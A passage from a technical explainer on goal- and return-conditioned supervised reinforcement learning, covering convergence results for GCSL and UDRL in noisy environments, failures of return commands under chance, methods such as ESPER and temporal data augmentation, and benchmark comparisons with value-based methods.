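Normalization alone doesn't guarantee convergence in longer tasks. The Q-values still describe an agent that behaves like the mixture after its first action, as in the example of the door. The full algorithm therefore uses a trajectory from one command as an example for another only if the two policies were almost equally likely to produce it. A tolerance ε sets how far the ratio of the two likelihoods may differ from 1. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with finite states and exact updates, the final policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most

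2γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, this is 180ε. Returns in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.006, which would rule out most sharing between goals. The main experiments used a simpler version than the one with the guarantee, leaving out the filter. In a separate test on a navigation task, adding the filter did no harm.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* argues that reweighting methods, including OCBC, give the agent no negative feedback. This is true of plain cloning, but less so of the normalized version. If an agent often goes north but rarely reaches G that way, north is more common in π_N than in π for G, so the ratio gives north a lower weight. The paper's variant uses failures more directly, since its training target for the original goal is a learned estimate of how close the agent came.

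### Even and skewed benchmarks

Eysenbach and colleagues compared normalized OCBC with GCSL by changing a few lines of the published GCSL code and running five random seeds for each task. The tasks came from the GCSL benchmark, in their original form and in two skewed forms.

| Version of the tasks | Source of the data | Median gain over GCSL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent's own attempts at the usual goals | 3% |
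| Skewed actions | A fixed dataset from a trained agent that took a random inferior action 95 percent of the time | About 149% |
| Skewed goals | The agent's own attempts at a narrower range of goals | About 62% |

For the skewed goals, the door task used only half of the possible angles, and the pushing task always set the same target position for the hand and the puck. The agents faced the same narrow range in training and testing.

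The pattern fits the theory. If the mixture gives every action about the same probability, dividing by it changes almost nothing, so plain OCBC does nearly as well as the normalized version. If the best action makes up only 5 percent of the data, plain OCBC keeps that 5 percent as a factor in the learned policy, and normalization cancels it. A skewed goal distribution has a similar effect because the common goals dominate the mixture.

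GCSL's good results on its own benchmark may therefore be partly due to how evenly that benchmark spreads its actions and goals. Eysenbach's group suspects that such benchmarks are accidentally easy and that the results may not carry over to real problems. The concern is reasonable, since a household robot would probably get many more requests for the kitchen than for the attic.

The size of the gains is less informative. The researchers designed the skewed tasks to expose the weakness, so the 149 percent gain shows how serious it can be but doesn't establish its typical severity. The comparisons also differed in how agents chose actions. On the original tasks, the paper reports each method with the rule that suited it better, which was sampling for GCSL and taking the most probable action for normalized OCBC. On the skewed tasks, both methods sampled. GCSL originally used the most probable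 action, but the paper doesn't report results for that version on the skewed tasks.

### Sharpening the policy without another round

The ratio of the two cloned policies has other uses. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, raise it to a power w:

π_w(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · [ π(a | s, g) / β(a | s) ]ʷ

With w = 0 the agent ignores the goal, and with w = 1 it follows ordinary OCBC. Larger values more strongly favor actions that lead to the goal. With w = 3, the agent that mostly went north goes east with probability 88 percent, the same as after three rounds of reweighting with a single command. The two match exactly only because the Q-values in that example stay fixed. In longer tasks, repeated rounds also improve what the agent does after its first action, whereas a larger w only strengthens a single improvement step.

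The method, CFGRL, uses a network that turns random noise into an action in small steps. One network learns the policies with and without the goal because training sometimes leaves the goal out. When the agent acts, it combines the network's outputs from both cases, so the user can change w without retraining.

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL on 24 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench with fixed datasets. In the largest point maze, it succeeded 30 percent of the time with w = 3, compared with 4 percent for the same kind of network with w = 1. On a task where a robot moves a cube using camera images, success rose from 13 to 37 percent. Success rose less on most other tasks, fell slightly on a few, and stayed at or near zero for every version on the hardest puzzles. The theory again guarantees an improvement only over the policy that ignores the goal. Frans and colleagues present CFGRL as a better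 way to extract a policy from existing data, not as a replacement for full reinforcement learning, and they have tested it only in simulation.

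## When repeated relabeling and imitation converges

In 2019, Ghosh and colleagues proved two theorems about GCSL. One gives a lower bound on the agent's success in any environment, and the other guarantees a near-optimal policy, but only if the environment is deterministic. Later work by Štrupl's group explains why randomness matters so much and how much of it the method can tolerate.

### A lower bound on success

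GCSL is meant to maximize J(π), the probability that the agent is at the commanded goal on the last step, averaged over goals. What it maximizes in training is a different quantity:

J_GCSL(π) = the average, over trajectories from π_old, of Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_T, T − t)

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, s_T is a trajectory's final state, and T − t is the number of steps left. The sum is the log-probability that π gives to the recorded actions when the final state is used as the goal. Ghosh's group simplifies the analysis by relabeling only with final states and taking all the data from one policy.

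The first theorem states that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

T is the episode length, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on π. α measures how far π has moved from π_old. It is the largest *total variation distance* between the two policies over all states, goals and horizons. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, so it is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

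The proof starts with only the trajectories that reached their commanded goal. For these, a standard result on policy optimization bounds J from below by a log-probability minus the penalty in α. The proof then adds the failed trajectories with their new labels. A log-probability is never positive, so the extra terms can only lower the bound. Terms that don't depend on π, such as the environment's transition probabilities, go into C.

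The penalty grows quickly. In a 50-step episode it is 9,800α², or 0.98 when α is only 0.01, and J can't exceed 1.

Raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee a better policy, because J may fall toward the bound as the bound rises. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and its lower bound is 20 percent. A new policy with a bound of 30 percent might succeed only 35 percent of the time. Improvement is certain only if the bound equals J at the current policy, because a higher bound then implies a higher J. Without relabeling, and with fresh data, the bound differs from J at the current policy only by a harmless constant. Relabeling adds a gap that depends on π. Ghosh and colleagues show that this gap disappears if the agent always reaches its goals, or if the trajectories that miss look like the ones that succeed. An agent that still has much to learn is unlikely to meet either condition.

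### A guarantee for deterministic environments

The second theorem requires a deterministic environment and a π_old with *full support*, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability in every state. Let π* be the policy with the highest J, and let π̃* be the policy with the highest J_GCSL. If the learned policy π is within total variation distance ε of π̃* for every state, goal and horizon, then

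J(π*) − J(π) < εT

Perfect imitation of the relabeled data therefore gives the best possible policy. An imperfect imitation that differs from this policy with probability at most ε on each step takes the same actions for a whole episode of T steps with probability at least 1 − εT. In a deterministic environment, the same actions lead to the same state, so imperfect imitation lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most εT. Over 50 steps, that is at most five percentage points if ε is 0.001, but if ε is 0.02 the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

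This theorem doesn't require repeated rounds. A robot that moves at random has full support, so cloning its relabeled trips once would be enough in principle. But the cloned policy has to be accurate for every goal, including those that random movement almost never reaches, such as the far corner of the ten-by-ten floor. This probably explains why Ghosh's agents learned much more slowly from random data than from their own improving attempts. The theorem also concerns policies that receive the horizon as an input, and most of those agents did not receive it.

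### Making the command part of the state

To find out what happens in noisy environments, Štrupl and colleagues needed a consistent way to compare the policies from successive rounds. They defined the *command extension* of an environment, in which the command becomes part of the state:

- A state is now a triple (s, h, g) of the original state, the remaining horizon and the goal.
- An action changes s as it did before, lowers h by 1 and leaves g alone.
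- The agent receives a reward of 1 if s satisfies the goal when h reaches 0, and no other reward.
- Each episode begins with a command drawn from a fixed distribution.

If the grid robot starts at (1,1) with the command "B in six moves", its extended state is ((1,1), 6, B). A move east takes it to ((2,1), 5, B). For commands about return, the original state must also include a running total of the rewards.

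The value of an extended state is the probability that the agent will fulfill its command, and averaging this value over the starting states gives J. This makes following commands an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which conventional algorithms such as Q-learning can provably solve. UDRL and GCSL use their own procedure, but the values can still be used to judge them.

The analysis simplifies both methods. It leaves out the replay buffer and keeps the distribution of commands fixed, so it doesn't cover the rising return commands that Srivastava's agents received.

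### Two states, two actions and one step

The procedure can fail even in a very small environment with two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in state 0 and takes a single action, 0 or 1. The action leads to the state with the same number with probability p, and otherwise to the other state. Each state is the commanded goal half the time. If p is above one half, the best policy always takes the action with the same number as the goal, and it succeeds with probability p.

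Suppose that p is 0.6 and that the agent starts with this best policy. In 1,000 episodes, the expected counts are as follows.

| Command | Action | Episodes ending in state 0 | Episodes ending in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0, in 500 episodes | 300 | 200 |
| State 1 | 1, in 500 episodes | 200 | 300 |

Relabeling does not use the command column. Of the 500 episodes that ended in state 0, 300 began with action 0, so the cloned policy takes action 0 only 60 percent of the time when the command is state 0. The wrong action also reaches the goal 40 percent of the time, so a single round reduces the success rate from 0.60 to 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52.

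The next round changes nothing, because each action still makes up half the data and the episodes that end in state 0 again divide 300 to 200. An agent that starts by choosing at random also reaches 0.52 after one round, up from 0.50. Here the policy immediately settles on choosing the right action with probability p instead of 1, although the title of the 2022 paper uses the word "diverge".

More data doesn't help, because with a million episodes the counts would be 300,000 and 200,000, and the learned probability would just be closer to 0.6. Štrupl and colleagues ran the example with 10,000 episodes per round and saw only small sampling fluctuations after the first round.

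| p | Best possible success rate | Success rate after cloning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.75. Near p = 1, the loss is about as large as the noise, so cloning roughly doubles the failure rate, from 1 percent to about 2 percent at p = 0.99.

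In this example, cloning also raises the lower bound while making the agent succeed less often. The best policy assigns zero probability to 40 percent of the relabeled actions. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its J_GCSL is minus infinity. After cloning, J_GCSL is about −0.67. The penalty in α is zero for a one-step episode, so the bound rises from minus infinity to a finite number.

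As in the two-task bandit, an agent that started with the best policy and always took the most probable action would avoid the loss here unless the commands were too uneven. If more than 60 percent were for state 0, the agent would switch to action 0 for both goals after one round.

### Why both policies can't be right

The failure isn't specific to this example. By Bayes' rule, cloning multiplies each action's odds in the mixture by how much more often that action leads to the goal than the other. At p = 0.6, the right action is 1.5 times as likely to reach the goal as the wrong one. If r is the ratio of action 0 to action 1 in the mixture, the odds of the right action are 1.5r for goal 0 and 1.5/r for goal 1. Their product is always 2.25, so changing the mixture raises the odds for one goal only by lowering them for the other. The agent therefore can't be nearly certain to act correctly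 for both goals.

Štrupl and colleagues prove a general version. If, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, then the policies can't converge to optimal ones. In a deterministic environment the argument fails because the wrong action never reaches the goal, which makes the ratio infinite. The result covers only the last step before the deadline, but conflicts earlier in an episode or between horizons can also cause problems.

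### Convergence without relabeling

The two-state agent would recover if it trained only on episodes that reached their commanded goal. Starting from random choice, its probability of taking the right action would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69 and 0.77 over three rounds and continue toward 1. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl et al.) shows that this restriction turns the procedure into reward-weighted regression, applied separately to each command. The restricted procedure therefore converges to the best policy even in noisy environments, but it discards every failed attempt.

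UDRL's buffer of best episodes can have a similar effect. If an episode's return is either 0 or 1 and the algorithm trains only on segments that run to the end of an episode, the buffer eventually holds only episodes with a return of 1. Every new command then specifies a return of 1, and UDRL becomes reward-weighted regression. Favoring the best episodes can also do harm when high returns are rare even for an agent that pursues them well and failed attempts end in very low returns. The agent may then keep pursuing high returns when an easy, moderate return would be better on average.

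### What near-deterministic means for success

Many of the environments used to test UDRL and GCSL contain only a little noise. The 2025 paper examines whether the methods still come close to the best policy in such environments. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions. The commands again come from a fixed distribution, and the first policy gives every action a positive probability. The paper also assumes unlimited data and a policy that fits the data exactly, so its results leave out the errors of neural networks and small samples, which cause much of the difficulty in practice.

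In a deterministic environment, the policy is optimal after the first round and stays optimal for every command that the agent can fulfill and may actually face. Suppose the grid robot has to get from (1,1) to B, the square (3,3), in exactly four moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six end at B, three starting east and three starting north. After training on random trips, the robot therefore goes east or north first with equal probability. At each later step, it chooses only among moves that led to B in the time left, so it always arrives. Pooling data from other goals does no harm, because a move that can't lead to B in time never appears with that label, however common it is in the mixture.

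The guarantee concerns arriving at a commanded time, so it does not conflict with Eysenbach and colleagues' finding that, on a small grid, repeated cloning never learned a good route to the less common goal. Their agent received a goal but no horizon, and they measured how quickly it arrived.

For environments with a little noise, the main result is that J is *continuous* at every deterministic environment, so the agent's success rate approaches the best possible one as the noise shrinks to zero. The measure of noise is the worst case over all states and actions, so a single very unreliable action is enough to make an environment count as noisy.

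The result holds for any finite number of rounds. However, the proof of continuity doesn't establish how low the noise must be, and the safe level might shrink as the number of rounds grows.

### Policies that jump while success does not

The policies themselves, however, can be discontinuous from the second round on, even at a deterministic environment, so arbitrarily small noise may greatly change the agent's choices.

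A one-step example, which isn't from the paper, shows how this happens. Actions A and B always lead to a goal X and never to a second goal Y. The agent receives each goal as its command half the time and starts by choosing at random. No episode ends in Y, so the agent has no data for that command and keeps choosing at random when it receives it. After two rounds, it still chooses A and B equally often for X.

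Now suppose that A leads to Y once in a million attempts. With unlimited data, the first round includes some episodes that end in Y, and all of them begin with A, so the agent learns to always take A when commanded to reach Y. In the second round, episodes with this command make up half the data, and nearly all of them end in X. The other half, commanded to reach X, is split evenly between A and B. Overall, A is taken in three quarters of the episodes, so the new policy for X chooses A 75 percent of the time. If B had rarely led to Y instead, the new policy for X would choose A 25 percent of the time.

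The jump from 50 to 75 percent doesn't shrink with the noise, but it has almost no effect on success because both actions reach X. The 2025 paper proves that, in general, the total probability of the optimal actions approaches 1 as the noise disappears, and only how it is split among them can jump. Štrupl's group calls this *relative continuity*.

Such a jump can matter in an environment that is already noisy. Suppose A reaches X 40 percent of the time and B reaches it 60 percent of the time, and all other attempts end in some third state. Without the rare slip to Y, the agent reaches X on 53 percent of its attempts after two rounds. With the slip, the rate is 48 percent, no matter how rare the slip is. Štrupl's group plots the same kind of jump in its own noisy example. So even when a simulator is almost exactly right, training in the real environment may give a noticeably different success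 rate.

### Infinitely many rounds

A result about any finite number of rounds does not show whether small errors build up if the algorithm runs forever. The sequence of policies also might not converge, so the analysis covers its *accumulation points*, which are policies that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

Štrupl's group showed that these policies remain near-optimal under small noise in two special cases. One places a condition on which combinations of starting state and command can begin an episode. The other requires the noise-free environment to have only one optimal policy. For these cases, the paper also gives error bounds and proves that convergence is *q-linear*, which means that each round reduces the remaining distance to the limit by at least a constant factor.

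The two-state example belongs to the second case, since each goal has only one right action when p is 1. The learned policy takes that action with probability p, which approaches 1 as the noise disappears. The robot on its way to B does not fit that case, because going east and going north are equally good first moves. Requiring a unique optimal policy excludes most navigation tasks, since they have several equally good routes. Whether the result holds for all near-deterministic environments is an open question.

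### Regularization and the Online Decision Transformer

A small change to the algorithm removes the need for special cases. After each round, the algorithm mixes the new policy with random choice:

π_next = (1 − ε) · π_cloned + ε · (equal probability for every action)

For this *regularized* version, Štrupl's group proves continuity after infinitely many rounds for any finite environment with exact updates. The mixing prevents any action from disappearing from the data, but it also makes the agent sometimes act at random. With an ε of 0.01, about 40 percent of 50-step episodes contain at least one random choice. In a task where one wrong move ruins the outcome, the regularized policy may therefore fail often despite the guarantee.

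The regularized version approximates the Online Decision Transformer (ODT), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ODT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next action from a sequence of recent states and the returns still to be collected. Its predecessor, the Decision Transformer, learns from a fixed dataset, which corresponds to roughly one round of UDRL. ODT continues training on episodes it collects itself. It also adds *entropy regularization*, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over several actions.

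To fit ODT into a command extension, Štrupl's group treats the last several states as one state and includes the reward collected so far. The desired return is the goal, and every episode has the same length. The match isn't exact, because the analysis omits ODT's replay buffer and mixes in a fixed share of random choice, which is only similar to rewarding entropy. The policy in the analysis also receives both the reward so far and the desired total, whereas ODT receives only the difference. The extra detail would make learning noisier with limited data but makes no difference with unlimited data. The theory therefore makes ODT's stability in near-deterministic environments plausible but doesn't prove it for the transformer people train in practice.

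### Two things to check before training

In a simulator, a practitioner can measure how noisy the environment is by repeatedly restoring a saved state, running the same sequence of actions, and counting how often the outcome is the same. Only the outcome specified in the command, such as the position of a box, needs to match. It is best to test sequences as long as the horizon, because small disturbances add up. If each action goes wrong 1 percent of the time, only about 61 percent of 50-step sequences run without an error. The problem is smaller for an agent that can see and correct its errors, but some errors, such as falling into a ditch, can't be corrected.

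Convergence also depends on whether different goals need different actions in the same states. In the two-state example, noise alone would not cause the failure. If one action were best for both goals, every round would make it more common in the mixture and the policy would converge to it. In UDRL, different returns and horizons can conflict in the same way as goals.

Comparing a trained agent's actions under different commands may not reveal a conflict, because averaging may already have made them similar. A safer test is to collect episodes that reached their original goals and compare the agent's actions in the states they share. Good results on a standard benchmark are weak evidence that conflicts are harmless, because its goals may be more evenly spread than those the agent will receive in use. If the environment is noisy and the goals do conflict, the success rate for each goal should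 be measured after every round, since the average over all goals can rise while success on the rarer ones falls.

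## Fixed datasets, lucky outcomes and benchmark results

UDRL and GCSL agents can correct some of their mistakes because they keep collecting new data. In *offline learning*, the algorithm gets a fixed dataset, such as recordings of people or robots, and must produce a policy without trying any actions itself. This suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous but records already exist. In this setting, OCBC consists of a single round of relabeling and cloning.

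### Decision Transformer and RvS

The best-known method of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Like its online successor, it predicts each action from the most recent states and actions and the returns still to be collected. The user sets the desired return at the start, and the algorithm updates it as in UDRL. The network is small compared with language models, typically having three layers and taking the last 20 steps as input.

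Emmons and colleagues introduced a simpler design, RvS ("reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), later that year. An ordinary network receives only the current state and a command, which can be a return or a goal. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) note in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with enough regularization, a two-layer network can outperform a transformer while using much less computation. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) tested both designs in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* On their processors, a Decision Transformer took 5 to 10 hours to train, while RvS took less than one.

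A very simple alternative to both methods, which Chen's group used as a baseline, is to sort the trajectories by return, keep the best few percent and clone them without any command. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantees for this baseline as for cloning with a return command. The advantage of the command is that the network can also learn from the poor trajectories, which the baseline discards. For instance, it can learn from them how a robot's legs respond to its motors.

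### A command that only luck can fulfill

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The second action's average reward is 0.5, half that of the first. The dataset has 1,000 episodes of each.

| Return | Episodes with the sure payment | Episodes with the gamble | Average earnings if this return is the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
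| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 0.5 |

As in the example of the two slot machines, a policy commanded to obtain the highest return in the data always gambles, and here its average return is 0.5. The 950 losses have a different label, so they don't affect what the policy does under this command. A larger dataset with the same proportions would give the same policy. HER overrates the icy shortcut for much the same reason.

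Here the user can solve the problem by asking for 1, but only if they know that 10 depends on luck. In other cases, a modest command also fails. Paster and colleagues describe an environment with three actions, equally common in the data. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third has a negative average return and never returns exactly 1. A third of the episodes with a return of 1 therefore began with the second action. A policy commanded to obtain 1 copies that proportion and averages 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5), or about −0.17.

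Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where no command makes the policy reliably choose the better action. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10 percent of the data, while the bad one gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90 percent. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a policy commanded to obtain 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5, when it could average 0.9. Commanding 0, the only other return in the data, makes the policy choose the good action about 1 percent of the time.

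Standard offline benchmarks seldom reveal this problem because most use simulated robots or Atari games, where chance plays little or no part. Paster's group points out that conversations, driving and unfamiliar surroundings are much less predictable.

### Separating choice from chance

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when a command is safe. They assume unlimited data and a policy that fits it exactly. The policy then fulfills a command reliably if, and only if, the outcome gives no extra information about where the agent's actions led:

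P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, outcome)

The label "obtain 10" fails this test because the gamble wins 5 percent of the time overall but 100 percent of the time in trajectories with that label. The label "take the gamble" passes because wins make up 5 percent of the trajectories with that label, the same as the overall rate. In a deterministic environment, every outcome passes because the history and the action determine the next state.

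Their method, ESPER, looks for labels that pass the test and turns them back into returns:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It trains against a second network, which uses the cluster to help predict the next state. The first network does well if its clusters help predict the agent's actions and badly if they help the second network.
2. A third network estimates the average return in each cluster.
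3. The policy clones the actions in the data, with the average return of the cluster as the command.

If ESPER puts all the gambles in one cluster and all the sure payments in another, their average returns are 0.5 and 1. Asking for the highest available return, now 1, leads to the sure payment. Schmidhuber's proposal to label actions with expected rewards had the same purpose, but ESPER averages over whole trajectories and needs no dynamic programming.

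The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method designed to keep its estimates low. The tests were the three-action gamble, Connect Four and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 percent chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the data came from a player who always played there. The best possible average return was 1 in each task.

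| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the Decision Transformer's average return in Connect Four. The text puts it at 0.2 at most, which corresponds to winning 60 percent of games. ESPER is clearly ahead by either figure, though with only three random seeds per method. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000, as expected if the label is the problem. ESPER's returns also came much closer to the commanded ones. This matters offline, where the user can't try different commands to see which works best.

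ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) also object that ESPER does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves. They add that two clusters with the same average return share a command, so the policy may blend two quite different behaviors.

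Their own method therefore doesn't use a return as the command. A network encodes the next 20 steps of each trajectory as a short list of numbers, z, and the policy receives z as its command. The training procedure penalizes z for containing information about chance. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the constraints are

MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0

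So z may record that the agent gambled but not whether it won. When the agent acts, the algorithm samples many values of z, estimates the average return that followed each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. This reintroduces a value function, but a simple one trained directly on observed returns without bootstrapping. If z meets the constraints exactly and the networks fit the data perfectly, the policy's true average return equals the estimate for the chosen z.

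Yang and colleagues tested this on Brandfonbrener's example with a rare good action. With 1,000 samples, their method came close to the best possible policy, while the return command and cloning only the successes both produced an agent that chose evenly among the actions. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, the methods did equally well when 30 percent of the actions in the data were random. When 70 percent were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, but Yang's method still learned reasonable policies. It also generally outperformed the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise.

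### How much noise a single round tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for environments with only a little randomness. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with each reward between 0 and 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Near-determinism.** Every action has a usual result in every state, and the next state or reward differs from it with probability at most ε.
- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share α of the data has exactly the commanded return.
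- **Consistency.** After every step, the desired return falls by the reward the agent received.

With unlimited data, the average return then falls short of the commanded one by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If the user picks the right command, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε · (1/α + 3) · H². In a fully deterministic environment ε is 0, so commanding the highest achievable return gives an optimal policy if that return occurs in the data.

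Because of the 1/α term, the bound allows less noise when the commanded return is rare. Take a ten-step task in which one action in 10,000 goes wrong. If a tenth of the data has the commanded return, the agent falls short by at most 0.12 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a thousand has it, the bound is 10.02, which guarantees nothing. The researchers show that the dependence on ε/α is unavoidable, apart from constant factors. A lucky return is a typical bad case because the same rare event makes it both unreliable and scarce. For the gamble with payments scaled to between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.025, so the bound is 2.1, although the agent can lose at most 1.

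Guarantees for value-based methods can hold without a near-deterministic environment or a well-chosen command, but they require data on the states and actions that the best policy would visit. They also depend on assumptions about the value network that are harder to interpret than those for cloning.

### Returns that almost never occur

Coverage can also fail without noise. In one example, an agent first chooses between two branches and then has up to 20 steps to collect rewards. On the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the agents that produced the data took it only a tenth of the time. On the other branch, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and they took it half the time. A single wrong action on either branch ends the rewards.

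On the good branch, a return of 3 requires three one-in-ten choices in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. On the other branch it requires six 50-50 choices, which happens about once in 64. A command for 3 therefore favors the worse branch, as does a command for any other positive return that both branches can produce. Only a return above 10 clearly indicates the good branch, and fewer than one in 10 billion trajectories collect that much. Q-learning needs only examples of the individual moves, because it can compute the value of repeating the good action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example like this to prove that the data needed for return-conditioned cloning can grow exponentially with episode length.

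They then tested a milder version with a point moving on a plane. The dataset contained random walks that tended toward the top right, and the goal was a region in the center. The Decision Transformer and RvS both did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method that avoids evaluating actions absent from the data. Both struggled when there was a reward only inside the goal. Neither achieved a positive return when the researchers surrounded the goal with a ring of negative rewards, because walks that reached the center usually lost more in the ring than they gained at the goal.

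On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, value-based methods beat both kinds of cloning in most tests. The gap was widest in mazes, where a four-legged robot had to combine parts of many aimless trips. The return-conditioned methods did best with 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. These demonstrations were good but imperfect and covered few situations, which made one of the two value-based methods unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

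### Joining parts of different trajectories

*Stitching* means joining parts of different trajectories into a route that no single trajectory took. Suppose half the trips in a dataset go from a house to a station, and the other half from the station to an airport. Q-learning would find the route from the house to the airport, because bootstrapping would carry the value of reaching the airport back to the station, and from there along the other trips to the house.

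Cloning relabeled data has no such mechanism. Relabeling pairs each state with later states of the same trajectory, so no training example has the house as its state and the airport as its goal, and collecting more trips of the same two kinds wouldn't add one. The network may still output the right action for that pair, but the usual guarantees of supervised learning cover only new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

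Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. A policy trained to clone the actions from all the trips, without any goal, sometimes drives from the house to the station and then on to the airport. The pooled data therefore contains the full route, but no relabeled pair does, because each pair comes from a driver who made only one of the two trips. The researchers call the missing ability *combinatorial generalization* because the agent has seen the state and the goal separately but never together.

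Return commands have the same problem. If every trajectory from some starting state earned 0, no example shows how to earn 1 from there, even if other trajectories passed through the same states and earned 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with the moving point and a wall. One group of trajectories went up from the start, and another went from the left side to the goal. RvS almost matched the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The Decision Transformer takes the history into account, and no trajectory that began at the start had ever turned toward the goal.

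RvS succeeded partly by accident. It followed the usual path from the start until it reached states where the data led to the goal. When the researchers added trajectories that went right from the start, RvS failed as well.

### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

Chen's group had reported that the Decision Transformer can stitch, and RvS had done well on the D4RL mazes, which were meant to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs in those tests occur together in the data, so an agent can succeed without stitching. They collected new data in the same mazes, confining each data-collecting policy to its own region. The Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled when tested on trips between regions.

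Their remedy changes only the training examples:

1. Before training, the algorithm groups all the states in the dataset into clusters of similar states.
2. It draws a normal example with a state, an action and a goal from later in the same trajectory.
3. With some fixed probability, it picks another state from the goal's cluster, usually one from a different trajectory.
4. It replaces the original goal with a state that came later in that other trajectory.

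In the airport example, a move from the house with the goal "station" is relabeled with the goal "airport". The action remains sensible because the agent can continue from the station as the other trip did. The policy still learns by cloning, and the change takes about five lines of code.

This *temporal data augmentation* improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. With camera images instead of coordinates, it helped RvS on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. One of these tasks used return commands. Its training data came from agents that had each collected one of two keys, and the test command was a return of 2, which required collecting both. The largest gain across all the experiments was a factor of 2.5. Neither training on ten times as much data nor adding layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

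The method depends on knowing which states are close together. Straight-line distance worked surprisingly well, but it could mislead the agent where a thin wall separates two neighboring squares. The proof also covers only one join per example, while a long route may need several. Goal-reaching by stitching can instead rely on values. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds the highest estimated Q-value to OCBC. This may close more of the gap with TD learning, but the agent then needs a value function again.

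### Cloning and value learning on OGBench

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison for goal commands in *OGBench*, a benchmark with 85 datasets, some designed to require stitching. They tuned six algorithms to a similar degree. One is goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, which is GCSL without new data. The other five learn values in different ways, including contrastive learning, two goal-conditioned relatives of IQL, and HIQL, which first picks an intermediate goal and then an action that leads there.

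The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five goals and eight random seeds. For the value-based methods, it shows the lowest and highest of the five scores. "Long trips" come from a noisy expert that kept heading for new random goals. "Short trips" cover at most four squares of the maze, so reaching distant goals requires stitching.

| Task | Data | Cloning | Value-based methods |
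|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | Long trips | 29 | 71–96 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | Short trips | 45 | 29–94 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | Random movement | 2 | 1–37 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | Long trips | 24 | 16–91 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | Short trips | 3 | 7–67 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Long trips | 8 | 21–89 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Short trips | 29 | 12–88 |
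| Dribbling a ball in an open arena | Complete attempts | 5 | 8–58 |
| Dribbling a ball in an open arena | Walking and dribbling separately | 24 | 1–21 |
| Robot arm, moving one cube | Random handling | 6 | 5–68 |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and locks | Random handling | 5 | 5–51 |
| Robot arm, puzzle with nine buttons | Random presses | 2 | 1–95 |

Cloning is furthest behind in manipulation, where it succeeds at most 6 percent of the time on the tasks in the table. In the button puzzle, each press also changes the neighboring buttons, and the data consists of presses in arbitrary order. Most presses in any trajectory are unrelated to the configuration that came up later, but cloning copies them anyway. It also does badly with random movement and very long routes. In the largest maze, the four-legged robot never reached its goal with cloning, while HIQL succeeded 65 percent of the time.

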